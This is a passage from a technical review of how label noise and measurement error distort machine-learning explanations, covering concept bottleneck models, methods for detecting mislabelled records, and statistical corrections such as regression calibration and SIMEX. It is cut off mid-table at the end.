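The method raised the accuracy of susceptible concepts by about 4 percentage points at both noise levels. But on CUB it raised species accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels, close to its largest gain with noisy labels (5.2 points, at 30% flips), so much of the benefit there may have little to do with noise. The gain at 40% flips was smaller than the variation between runs.

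The second remedy is to choose which concepts an expert should check. Checking the most susceptible concepts would help most, but finding them requires a model trained on clean labels, so the researchers ranked concepts by uncertainty instead. They measured this as the entropy of the predicted probability, which is highest when the probability is 0.5. With 20% of CUB labels flipped, correcting five random concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five most uncertain raised it to 71.2%. Correcting the ten most uncertain raised it to 82.0%.

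With 40% of labels flipped, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised accuracy only to 10.7%, or 12.4% with sharpness-aware training, because the weights in f were still wrong. The mathematical argument for using uncertainty to choose which concepts to correct assumes that all concepts have roughly equal weights, which conflicts with the study's finding that concepts susceptible to noise are unusually influential.

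### Concept Preference Optimization

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss used to train g. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log π(c), where π(c) is the probability g gives to the recorded label c. It treats every recorded label as correct. The new loss, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), assumes only that the recorded label is better than a guess drawn from g's own predictions. CPO adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

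At each training step, the algorithm draws a random guess c′ for each concept using g's current probabilities. If neither value is favoured in advance, the loss is

−log σ(log π(c) − log π(c′)) = −log [π(c) / (π(c) + π(c′))]

where σ is the logistic function. If the guess matches the recorded label, the fraction is one half whatever g predicts, so the loss is constant and the model does not change. If they differ, π(c) and π(c′) add up to 1, and the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy. The guess differs with probability 1 − π(c), so on average CPO multiplies the usual update by 1 − π(c). On the log-odds scale, the size of the update changes from 1 − π(c) to (1 − π(c))².

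Penaloza and colleagues prove that label noise shifts CPO's average update less than it shifts the average cross-entropy update. The proof relies only on CPO's updates being smaller, so it would also hold for a cross-entropy loss that had been halved.

CPO also shrinks the updates from correct labels more than those from wrong ones. Suppose g rightly gives "orange beak" a probability of 0.9. A correct label then produces an update of 0.1 under cross-entropy and 0.01 under CPO, while a wrong label produces updates of 0.9 and 0.81. The theorem therefore does not explain why CPO works. More plausibly, CPO works because its updates shrink quickly once g has nearly fitted a label, so training pushes g less towards memorising the wrong labels completely.

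CPO also makes g less confident. If 80% of the recorded labels for a certain kind of picture are positive, cross-entropy settles at a probability of 0.80, while the formula for CPO's average update implies 0.67.

The researchers trained g and f jointly and left the species labels correct. Besides flipping concept labels uniformly, they tested two more realistic patterns on CUB. In one, the flip rate rose from 10% for labels the original annotator was sure of to 40% for those the annotator was least sure of. In the other, they changed labels within groups of related concepts, such as wing colours. Each table cell gives the result with cross-entropy, then with CPO. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

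| Errors in the concept labels | Species accuracy | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 75.3% and 80.0% | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| By annotator's confidence | 73.3% and 79.3% | 0.88 and 0.91 |
| Within groups, 20% | 71.9% and 79.3% | 0.85 and 0.89 |
| Within groups, 40% | 68.2% and 78.0% | 0.65 and 0.70 |

CPO improved both measures in every row and added only about 5% to the training time, but it protected species predictions much better than concept predictions. With 40% of the groups altered, species accuracy was only 2 percentage points below its clean value, while concept AUC had lost more than half of its margin over random guessing. Part of the gain in species accuracy may come from the smaller concept updates, which give the correct species labels more influence in joint training.

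### Random flips and real annotation errors

Park and colleagues also tried flipping labels within groups of related concepts and flipping the labels of neighbouring concepts together. The results were similar to those for independent flips, but concept accuracy was slightly lower at high noise levels. However, real errors in CUB differ from all of these patterns.

For each photograph, one crowdworker without expertise in birds labelled the concepts, and some workers called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph received it. Later studies, including the one by Park and colleagues, treat the resulting labels as clean data.

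Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these species-level labels agree with the original annotations on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Some disagreements are annotators' mistakes. Others arise because the bird's pose hides part of its body, or because the vote gives males and females the same labels even where they look different.

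Errors in the species-level labels are the same in every photograph of a species. A network can reproduce them by recognising the species and predicting its standard list of concepts, including the colour of legs that are out of view. This would explain how models match about 96% of the species-level labels when the original annotations match only 82%. Random flips vary between photographs of the same species, which disrupts this shortcut. Flip experiments therefore probably exaggerate how much real errors reduce accuracy, and they reveal little about concepts that a model predicts from the wrong evidence.

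Saralajew and colleagues found that classifiers given the original annotations for each photograph identified at most 37.5% of birds, while published concept models exceed 70%. The annotations contain errors, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, but the difference suggests that the models use information beyond the named concepts. Even when the researchers restricted g to small patches of the image, models trained on species-level labels used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail.

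The shared lists also make correcting concepts by hand look more effective than it is. Every species has a unique list, so a complete set of corrections identifies the species. The 99.8% accuracy after clean training depends on this, and a birdwatcher who corrects only what she can see in the photograph should expect lower accuracy.

Medical concept labels can have systematic errors too. Koh and colleagues also trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs. Radiologists had assessed most of these concepts only in patients with at least one clearly arthritic knee. Following an earlier study, Koh and colleagues marked them as absent for everyone else. The labels therefore miss any bone spurs in patients with healthier knees, which makes bone spurs look like a more reliable sign of arthritis than they are.

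Machine-made labels are becoming more common. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes its concept labels from a vision-language model, describes them as noisy and often incomplete, and tests training with as few as 3% of them. Park and colleagues report that ChatGPT's labels of the CUB concepts for each species agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time. Agreement that low on yes-or-no labels probably means that the measure ignores concepts both sources marked as absent. A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the human labels. ChatGPT gave every photograph of a species the same list, so even a wrong list could help to identify the bird.

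## Finding the corrupted records

If wrong labels distort an explanation, a strange-looking explanation might help people find them. Researchers have tested this idea on image classifiers. They have also developed other methods, which flag labels that are hard for a model to predict or that make its predictions worse.

### Attribution maps of mislabelled pictures

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to tell birds from dogs after flipping 10% of the labels on its 8,600 training pictures. Its accuracy on test pictures was 88%, compared with 94% for a network trained without the flips. They then compared attribution maps of the same training picture from two networks, one trained with the right label for that picture and the other with the wrong label.

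Structural similarity compares the local patterns of two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. It ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods tested, which included plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. Someone looking at the maps these methods produce would probably not notice which pictures had wrong labels.

The maps may still have described the networks correctly. An attribution method uses the model and the picture but not the picture's recorded label, so a wrong label can affect the map only by changing the model. One label among 8,600 changes the model very little unless the network memorises it. Uniform flips of 10% would shrink every attribution by a fifth, but the researchers removed any such shrinkage by rescaling all the maps to the same range before comparing them.

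High structural similarity also does not prove that two maps rank the pixels similarly. In another test, the researchers made maps for pictures of clothes using two networks, one trained on clothes and the other on handwritten digits. For plain gradients, the structural similarity between the maps was 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was only 0.001. The researchers report only structural similarity for the mislabelled pictures, so the pixel rankings may have changed more than the maps' appearance suggests.

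In one study, researchers asked 54 people to imagine testing dog-breed classifiers for a company that sells them. Participants saw pictures, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of attribution map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For the three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels. Participants rejected the faulty model overwhelmingly because of its wrong predictions, not its maps.

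People can often see that a model has confused a pug with a beagle. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that participants might behave differently in a task they know nothing about. A doctor cannot check a predicted hypertension risk of 18% as easily, so a faulty model could go unnoticed.

### Filters that compare several models

Brodley and Friedl look for labels that models trained on other records fail to predict. Their filter has four steps:

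1. Divide the training records into four parts.
2. Train three different models on three of the parts: a decision tree, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar record.
3. Compare each model's predictions with the recorded labels in the remaining part, and repeat until every record has been in that part once.
4. Delete the records that the models misclassify, then train the final model on the rest.

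A majority filter deletes a record if at least two of the three models predict a label different from the recorded one, while a consensus filter requires all three to do so. Suppose that each model independently misclassifies 20% of correctly labelled records and reproduces 20% of wrong labels. The majority filter would then delete 10.4% of the correct records and keep 10.4% of the wrong ones. The consensus filter would delete only 0.8% of the correct records but keep 48.8% of the wrong ones.

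Real models tend to make mistakes on the same records, which makes filters less precise. The table gives the results at 20% noise, where a label counts as wrong only if the researchers swapped it.

| Filter and type of mistake | Land cover | Credit approval | Road images | Outdoor scenes | Fire severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: correct labels deleted | 20% | 25% | 30% | 8% | 36% |
| Majority: wrong labels kept | 18% | 32% | 28% | 18% | 21% |
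| Consensus: correct labels deleted | 7% | 7% | 13% | 1% | 21% |
| Consensus: wrong labels kept | 42% | 59% | 41% | 33% | 36% |

Filtering still improved predictions. On the land-cover data, the majority filter raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 76.5% to 85.0%, close to the classifier's 87.3% without added noise. But when wrong labels are uncommon, most of the deleted records have correct labels. At a noise level of 5%, the same filter deleted 569 land-cover records, including 101 of the 106 with wrong labels.

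### Confident learning

A filter that flags misclassified records treats them all alike, even those on which the model was nearly undecided. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses the predicted probabilities to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong. As with the filters, each record's predictions come from a model trained on other records.

Each class's threshold is the average probability the model gives that class among the records labelled with it. If a record's probability for a class reaches that class's threshold, the method counts the record as a likely member of the class. If the record reaches more than one threshold, the method chooses the most probable of those classes. Separate thresholds help when the model is generally more confident about one class than another, as often happens when one class is rare.

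In a hypothetical clinic, the records list 200 patients as ill and 800 as healthy. The average predicted probability of illness is 0.70 for patients labeled "ill", and the average predicted probability of health is 0.85 for those labeled "healthy". These averages serve as the thresholds for counting a patient as probably ill or probably healthy. A patient labeled "healthy" with a 75% predicted risk of illness therefore counts as probably ill. A patient labeled "ill" with a 40% predicted risk has a 60% predicted probability of health, which reaches neither threshold, so the patient is not counted.

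| Recorded label | Probably ill | Probably healthy | Not counted | Rescaled to all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill (200) | 120 | 30 | 50 | 160 ill, 40 healthy |
| Healthy (800) | 25 | 475 | 300 | 40 ill, 760 healthy |

The last column scales up the counts in each row to cover all its records, keeping the proportions the same. By this estimate, 200 patients are truly ill, of whom 40 (20%) are wrongly labeled "healthy", and 40 of the 800 healthy patients (5%) are wrongly labeled "ill". The default version of the method flags the 30 and 25 records whose labels disagree with the count. Other versions use the rescaled table to estimate how many labels are wrong and delete that many records, starting with those whose labels are least plausible.

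Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on the CIFAR-10 image collection with 20% of labels wrong. The default version found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were actually wrong. At the lower figures, deleting every flagged picture from the 50,000 used for training would remove about 8,600 with wrong labels and 4,200 with correct ones. Training on the remaining pictures raised test accuracy from about 79% to 91%.

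Human-written labels with no added flips are harder to judge. The researchers checked a random 500 of the pictures that one version of the method flagged in ImageNet, a much larger collection. They found problems in 58% of them, such as a wrong label, two objects in one picture or two categories that overlap.

### Scoring records by the harm they do

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training record affects a model's predictions. To find wrong labels, researchers first collect a small set of records with verified labels. They then look for training records that worsen the model's predictions on that set.

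The most direct way would be to delete each record in turn and retrain, but this would take far too long for a large network. A cheap approximation asks what one more training step on a record z would do to the loss on a trusted record q:

change in loss on q ≈ −η · ∇loss(q) · ∇loss(z)

Here η is the size of the step, and each gradient ∇ lists how the loss changes with each of the network's parameters. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the step raises the loss on q, so z is harmful. TracIn, a widely used method, adds up such products over several stages of training. Influence functions instead estimate how the final parameters would change if training gave z slightly more weight, which requires the curvature of the loss.

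In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (September 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues compared these methods on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with 20% of labels wrong and another 5,000 with trusted labels. Besides the loss, they measured how well the network does on a trusted picture by the raw score it gives the correct class, and by the margin between that score and the highest score of any other class. The table shows the percentage of the 4,500 most suspicious pictures that had wrong labels.

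| Method | Loss | Score of the correct class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training step | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence functions | 65% | 49% | 78% |

Choosing pictures at random gave 20%. Two methods that measured only how similar the pictures were did only slightly better (21% and 22%), because a picture of a cat labelled "dog" still looks like other pictures of cats.

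The best combination in the table, TracIn with the score of the correct class, found about 3,700 of the roughly 9,000 wrong labels. Deleting the 4,500 pictures and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points when TracIn used the loss, the usual choice. A developer who doesn't know which labels are wrong can't calculate the percentages in the table, but can estimate the gain in accuracy on trusted data. For each method, the measure that detected errors best also gave the largest gain.

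The measure also determines which errors the method finds. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with explanations that belonged to different questions. They scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Measures based on the model's answer detected wrong answers well (0.64 to 0.94), while measures based on its explanation were nearly useless for this (0.11 to 0.13). The explanation-based measure worked better for mismatched explanations.

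Influence scores can also work without trusted data. A record's self-influence is its effect on the model's loss for that same record. Self-influence tends to be high when the label is wrong, because few other records support that label. In a small trial with 50 examples, Adebayo and colleagues had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find mislabelled pictures this way. They call the result promising but say it needs much more testing.

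### Unusual attributions and contradicting neighbours

Attributions may be more useful to a program that compares thousands of them than to a person looking at a few maps. Jin and colleagues propose a method that calculates, for every training record, how much each neuron in one layer contributes to the output. A statistical model then divides the records into two groups by their patterns of contributions. The method treats one group as corrupted, removes the neurons that best distinguish the groups and continues training on the other group.

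The abstract reports gains on pictures with wrong labels, but according to the paper's experiments section, the tests covered only errors in the inputs. The scores also do not use the recorded label, so a wrong label that the network has not memorised has almost no effect on them. Attribution maps have the same limitation.

The evidence that the method finds corrupted records is also weak. The researchers corrupted half of the training pictures but did not report how many of them ended up in the right group. At five of eight noise levels, a new network trained on only the supposedly good pictures was less accurate than one trained on all the pictures. At one of those levels, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 63.1%. The complete method reached 79% to 80% accuracy at every level, but that gain may come from removing neurons and training for longer.

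In a network of linked records, such as papers that cite each other, the links provide further evidence of which labels are wrong. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction*, score each record by how strongly records with other labels influence it, through both links and similar attributes. A paper labelled "biology" with strong connections to physics papers gets a high score. The method then replaces its label with a weighted mixture of the recorded label and the predictions for its neighbours, rather than deleting the paper.

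With 20% of the labels wrong in Cora, a set of linked research papers, the method reached 80.9% accuracy, compared with 70.3% for an ordinary graph network. The researchers prove that a simple cut-off can separate right from wrong labels if every record receives more than half of its influence from records of its true class. A biology paper that draws mainly on physics violates this condition, so the method may wrongly change its label.

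### A detector trained on the same errors

Most of these detectors learn from the records they are supposed to check. Brodley and Friedl acknowledge that a filter trained on wrong labels is bound to make some mistakes. When errors are scattered at random, the correct labels usually outweigh the wrong ones. But errors that depend on the features can form a pattern, which the detector may learn as if it were correct.

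In the earlier example of a gene variant that raises the risk of a disease, doctors miss 10% of cases in group A and 40% in group B. Suppose each group has 1,000 carriers and 1,000 non-carriers, so 500 of the 4,000 labels are wrong. The table shows the share of patients with a positive label before and after cleaning. The filter deletes every record whose label differs from that of most similar patients, and confident learning is used in its default version.

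| Patients | True rate | Recorded | After the filter | After confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers, group A | 90% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Carriers, group B | 90% | 54% | 100% | 54% |
| Non-carriers, group A | 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Non-carriers, group B | 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The filter removes the false difference between the groups, but only because most carriers in group B still have a correct label. If doctors missed 60% of cases in group B, only 36% of its carriers would have a positive label. The filter would then delete all 360 correctly diagnosed carriers and keep the 540 missed cases. A model trained on the remaining records would predict that carriers in group B never get the disease.

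Confident learning widens the false difference among carriers from 27 to 46 percentage points. Carriers in group B have a predicted risk of only 0.54, below the average of 0.64 among all patients recorded as ill. They fall short of both thresholds, so the method does not flag the 360 missed cases among them, although it does clean the carriers in group A. This example violates the method's main assumption that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class.

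### What filtering costs

Even where the filter removes the false effect of the group, it exaggerates the effect of the variant. It deletes 450 records with wrong labels, but also the correct records of 200 healthy carriers and 150 ill non-carriers. In the cleaned data, the variant therefore determines the disease completely, and its SHAP score is 0.50 in either direction instead of the correct 0.40.

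Confident learning, a method for finding mislabeled records, can also flag records whose labels are correct. When Northcutt and colleagues applied it to Amazon reviews, using a simple model that ignores word order, most of the flagged ratings seemed to be real mistakes. But the method also flagged a one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The rating was right, and the model had failed to detect the sarcasm. Deleting such reviews would make praise look like a more reliable sign of a high rating than it is.

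Filtering can also erase a whole class that the models cannot predict, as it nearly did with the days that had fires. In the hypertension example, the predicted risk is below 50% in both districts, so a majority filter would delete all 480 recorded diagnoses as errors, although every one is correct.

A consensus filter deletes fewer unusual cases than a majority filter, because it keeps an exception if even one model has learned it. Brodley and Friedl recommend it when data are scarce. They prefer the majority filter when data are plentiful, because keeping wrong labels generally harmed accuracy more than deleting correct ones. That advice may not suit someone who wants to learn from the model, since the correct records a filter deletes are often the exceptions to the model's rules.

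Accuracy does not measure this harm. In the gene example, models trained on the recorded data, the filtered data and the data from confident learning all make the same yes-or-no decisions but give very different explanations.

None of these cleaning studies tests whether cleaning makes explanations more correct. Jin and colleagues and Ju and colleagues judge their methods by predictive performance. Northcutt and colleagues, Li and colleagues and the study of interactive cleaning described below also measure how many errors they find. Brodley and Friedl come closest to examining an explanation, because they report the size of decision trees trained on cleaned data, but they do not report whether the trees contain the right splits. Adebayo and colleagues examine explanations but do not clean the data. Researchers could test the effect of cleaning on explanations by adding a third set of models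 to the noise-injection protocol described earlier. These models would be trained on data that has been corrupted and then cleaned, and their explanations compared with those of the models trained on clean data.

### Checking labels instead of deleting records

In the gene example, a healthy carrier in group B and a carrier whose disease the doctors missed have identical records, so any detector that uses only those records must give both the same score. A new examination could tell them apart. Re-examining all 460 group B carriers labeled negative would correct 360 labels and restore the true rate of 90%.

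*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) describes CINCER, a program that uses an explanation to make such checks more productive. CINCER examines new records as they arrive. It takes the model's predicted probability for the label it rates most probable and subtracts the probability for the recorded label. In the experiments, it treated a record as suspicious if the difference was at least 0.2. It then uses an approximation of influence functions to find the training record that contributed most to the suspicion. A person sees both records and can correct either one.

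Suppose the model predicts that a new picture of a handwritten digit is a 4, but the picture is labeled 9. CINCER might show an older picture, labeled 4, that led to this prediction. If the older label is right, the new one is probably wrong. If the older picture is really a 9, correcting its label removes the cause of the false alarm and helps the model classify later pictures.

CINCER partly solves the problem that an old error can make the model accept new errors that resemble it. With 20% of labels wrong, CINCER found about 75% of the mislabelled records, compared with about 50% for the other methods tested. Only about 5% of its questions concerned two records that were both correct. Correcting the older records also led to better predictions than deleting them.

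Teso and colleagues tested only random errors. They note that systematic errors are likely to mislabel whole groups of records, and they leave methods for correcting several records at once to future work. In the hypertension example, the older record that supports a wrong label may itself be mislabelled because of a missed diagnosis in the same district. A person who checks both records against the medical files will find no diagnosis in either file and approve both labels.

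Detecting systematic errors like these requires labels from an independent source. In the hypertension example, measuring the blood pressure of 200 randomly chosen patients in each district would reveal about 60 cases in each, but the same patients' medical records would list about 60 in the richer district and 36 in the poorer one.

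## Correcting for error and making explanations more stable

If the clinic measured the blood pressure of 400 of its 2,000 patients, it could correct at most 400 records. It would also learn that doctors in the poorer district miss about 40% of cases, and an analyst could use that rate to correct a model of all 2,000 patients. Measuring some patients twice shows how large the errors in a noisy attribute are, so an analyst can correct for those too. These corrections change the model instead of the records, and they are only as good as the error estimates they use.

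### Subtracting the error from the covariances

Least squares needs two things from the data: the matrix S of variances and covariances among the recorded attributes, and the list c of each attribute's covariance with the target. The coefficients are b = S⁻¹c. Classical error inflates S and leaves c alone, so an analyst who knows the covariance matrix of the errors, E, can subtract it:

b = (S − E)⁻¹c

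In the earlier example, only blood pressure affects the risk score, body weight has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and the cuff's error varies as much as true blood pressure does. The recorded variance of blood pressure is 2. Subtracting the error variance of 1 turns the equations for the coefficients into

b₁ + 0.8b₂ = 1

0.8b₁ + b₂ = 0.8

The solution is (1, 0), the correct coefficients, instead of the 0.26 and 0.59 that the uncorrected fit gives.

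The result depends heavily on the error variance that the analyst assumes.

| Assumed error variance | Blood pressure | Body weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.2 | 2.25 | −1.00 |

Overestimating the noise variance by 20% makes body weight look strongly protective. The correction is sensitive to this error because body weight predicts most of the variation in true blood pressure. Among patients of equal weight, the readings have a variance of 1.36, of which only 0.36 is signal and 1 is noise. Subtracting 1.2 instead of 1 leaves 0.16, less than half of the true signal.

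Correcting only one of several noisy attributes can also make a coefficient less accurate. Suppose the clinic's scales have a small error too, with a variance of 0.25. The coefficient of body weight, whose true value is zero, is then 0.43 before any correction. Correcting for the scales alone raises it to 0.59, while correcting for both devices brings it to zero. *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* warns of this problem and advises researchers to examine the error in every attribute before adjusting for any.

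### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces the noisy attribute with an estimate of its true value. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* describes the procedure: the analyst fits an equation that predicts the true value from the recorded one and the other attributes, then uses the prediction in the main model. The analyst can fit the equation using a subset of patients whom the clinic also measured with an exact device, or using repeated readings.

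In the example, the calibration equation estimates blood pressure as 0.26W + 0.59X₂, where W is the cuff reading and X₂ is body weight. Fitting the risk score to this estimate and to body weight gives coefficients of 1 and 0, respectively. The calibration equation has to include body weight. If the analyst calibrates from the cuff reading alone, using 0.5W, the coefficients are 0.53 and 0.59, and body weight still ranks first.

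The calibrated model makes exactly the same predictions as the uncorrected one, so correcting the explanation does not reduce accuracy here. The uncorrected coefficients describe how the prediction changes with the recorded values, while the corrected coefficients of 1 and 0 describe how true blood pressure and weight affect the risk. If a clerk enters a higher weight for a patient, the prediction still rises by 0.59 per unit, because the calibrated model uses her weight to estimate her blood pressure.

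Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, give an example from an Australian maternity clinic. Using one blood-pressure reading per woman and adjusting for age, they found that a rise of 10 mmHg went with a rise of 1.18 μmol/L in creatinine, a marker of kidney function. The clinic had taken readings every half hour, and four readings per woman implied a reliability ratio of 0.6. Regression calibration raised the estimate to 2.04. It also widened the 95% confidence interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23, because it divides the estimate by a number below one, which magnifies the random error too.

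In simulations that supplied the information needed to estimate the error variance, regression calibration had a median bias of 0.8%. The method became unstable when the reliability ratio was very low, and it is only approximate for logistic regression. With just 125 records, the uncorrected estimate was closer to the truth on average (a mean squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.026), because its bias added less error than the extra variability introduced by the correction.

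### Adding noise to see what noise does

SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation) corrects for error in an attribute without needing a formula for the error's effect. The analyst adds more error to the attribute, refits the model at several noise levels, and draws a curve through the results. The analyst then extends the curve back to zero error to get the corrected estimate.

If the true slope is 1 and the reliability ratio is 0.5, the recorded data give a slope of 0.5. Adding extra error with the same variance as the original lowers the slope to 0.33, and adding twice that variance lowers it to 0.25. A quadratic curve through these three points gives an estimate of 0.75 at zero error. This halves the bias, but the estimate is still 25% too small because the slope isn't a quadratic function of the error variance. The slope is 1/(2 + v), where v is the added variance divided by the original error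 variance. Extrapolating with this formula to zero error, where v = −1, would give exactly 1.

The shortfall can affect a ranking. In the example of blood pressure and body weight, the same procedure gives coefficients of 0.44 and 0.45, so the irrelevant attribute still ranks slightly higher.

Nab and Groenwold's comparison is consistent with this arithmetic. SIMEX raised the creatinine estimate only to 1.67, and its median bias in the simulations was −19%. Its confidence intervals were misleading in large samples. With 10,000 records in the linear simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 53% of the time. Nab and Groenwold therefore prefer regression calibration. SIMEX still has the advantage that an analyst can apply the same steps to the permutation importance of a random forest, or to any other number derived from a model, as long as retraining is practical. For such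 models, though, nobody knows the right curve in advance.

### Quantitative bias analysis

Often nobody has measured the errors. Analysts can then use quantitative bias analysis to estimate the result under a range of plausible assumptions about them. In *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues (2025) call the assumed quantities, such as error variances or misclassification rates, bias parameters. An analyst can try several values or draw them from a probability distribution. In the creatinine example, Nab and Groenwold drew the error variance from a distribution between 37 and 59, with most weight near 48. The estimates from regression calibration ranged from 1.75 to 2.38, so uncertainty about the error variance affected the result much less than ignoring the error would have.

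The correction that Jiang and colleagues tested on random forests with misclassified attributes was a bias analysis. One way to carry out such an analysis is to simulate the true values record by record:

1. Draw a pair of plausible error rates.
2. Calculate, for each record, the probability that the true value is a yes.
3. Draw a simulated true value for every record from that probability.
4. Retrain the forest on the simulated values and recalculate the importance scores.
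5. Repeat many times and report the spread of each score and rank.

Step 2 has to use the patient's outcome as well as the recorded attribute. In the earlier example with 300 smokers among 1,000 patients, 79% of recorded smokers really smoke. If a disease affects 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, that share is 89% among the ill and 74% among the healthy. In the recorded data, smoking then appears to raise the risk by 15 percentage points instead of 20. Simulating smoking with the separate shares restores the 20-point difference on average. Using 79% for all recorded smokers, and a single rate for all recorded non-smokers, reduces the difference to 12 points, which is worse than no correction. If the forest contains other attributes that are correlated with smoking, the probabilities have to depend on those too.

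With real data, the result is only as credible as the assumed error rates. The data can sometimes rule out certain rates, such as those that imply a negative number of smokers, but they can't show which rates are correct.

Few researchers correct for measurement error. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues cite a review of 565 medical studies in which 44% mentioned measurement error, but only 7% of those, about 17 studies, investigated or corrected it. Their own search found 17 software tools for bias analysis, but few options for misclassified categories.

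### Estimating the true inputs during training

For neural networks, the usual corrections are hard to apply because there is no single coefficient to adjust. Ting (2026), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, presents LatentNN, which treats the true value of every input as unknown and estimates it while training the network. It minimises

Σ (y − f(z))²/σ_y² + Σ (x − z)²/σ_x²

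where x is the recorded input, z is the estimate of the true input, and σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations of the errors in the input and the target. The first sum rewards estimates that fit the target, and the second penalises estimates that stray far from the record. Training starts with z equal to x and then adjusts both z and the network's parameters.

For a known linear relationship, the best z is a weighted average of the measured x and the x implied by y. Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x, and a patient's cuff reading and risk score are both 2. The score implies a true blood pressure of 1. If σ_x is 1 and σ_y is 0.2, the reading gets a weight of 1% and the implied value gets 99%, so z is 1.01.

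Ting trained networks on 1,000 simulated records with y = 2x and input errors that varied as much as the true inputs. The ordinary network learned about half the true slope, while LatentNN recovered the full slope on average. With three correlated inputs and equally large errors, the ordinary network's prediction rose by 0.2 for each one-unit rise in the true target, and LatentNN's rose by 0.7. In simulated stellar spectra, the corresponding increase for LatentNN was at least about 0.95 with 10 or 30 wavelengths, but only 0.5 with three wavelengths and brightness errors of 10%. Ting recommends the method when errors are smaller than about half the spread of the true inputs.

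These results are about predictions, and their implications for attributions are less clear. In the tests with several artificial inputs, a single hidden quantity determined all the inputs. Many ways of dividing the weight among them would fit the true values equally well, so the tests can't show whether LatentNN gives each input the correct attribution.

Medical data also pose a problem that spectra may not. LatentNN treats every mismatch between the target and the prediction as measurement error, so σ_y has to include the variation from all other causes of the outcome. Suppose those causes contribute as much variance to the risk score as blood pressure does, but the analyst still enters σ_y = 0.2. The formula for Deming regression, the linear version of the method, would then give a slope of 3.97, about twice the true value of 2, while an uncorrected fit gives 1.

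McCoy and colleagues apply the same idea to a sum of many small decision trees, and find that a model with a better explanation can make worse predictions. In one simulation, the target was −1 for inputs below zero and 1 for inputs above it. The corrected model learned a sharp jump close to the true one, while the ordinary model learned a gradual rise. But noise can turn a true input just above zero into a recorded input of −0.2. The corrected model then predicts about −1 when the answer is 1, while the ordinary model predicts about 0 and makes a smaller squared error. Across their simulations, the corrected model came closest to the true function but was not consistently better at predicting from new noisy inputs. An analyst who chose between the two models by testing them on noisy held-out records could easily pick the one with the more misleading explanation.

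### Correcting the loss for wrong labels

For labels, Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, change the loss so that its average over the label errors equals the loss on correct labels. As before, ρ₁ is the probability that a true positive gets a negative label, and ρ₀ the probability of the opposite mistake. If ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) are the losses of a prediction when the label is positive and negative, the corrected losses are

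ℓ*(1) = [(1 − ρ₀)ℓ(1) − ρ₁ℓ(0)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

ℓ*(0) = [(1 − ρ₁)ℓ(0) − ρ₀ℓ(1)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

Suppose a patient who is ill has a predicted risk of 0.8, ρ₁ is 0.3 and ρ₀ is 0.1. With squared error, ℓ(1) is 0.04 and ℓ(0) is 0.64. The corrected loss is −0.26 if her label is positive and 0.74 if it is negative. Her label is positive with probability 0.7, so the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04, which equals ℓ(1), the loss with a correct label.

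On simulated data with 40% of the labels corrupted, Natarajan and colleagues report more than 88% accuracy. However, the correction's guarantee holds only on average. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that the corrected loss can be negative even if the original never is. With the cross-entropy loss, a large network can lower the corrected loss without limit by assigning ever higher probability to the recorded labels, so the correction doesn't prevent memorisation.

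A flexible model that minimises the corrected loss without memorising learns the probability

(recorded rate − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

In the hypertension example, doctors never diagnose a healthy patient, so ρ₀ is zero and the formula divides each district's recorded rate by the share of cases that doctors find. The table gives the results for different assumptions about the share of cases they miss.

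| Assumed miss rate, richer and poorer district | Estimated risk, richer and poorer | Apparent effect of the poorer district |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% and 18% | −12 points |
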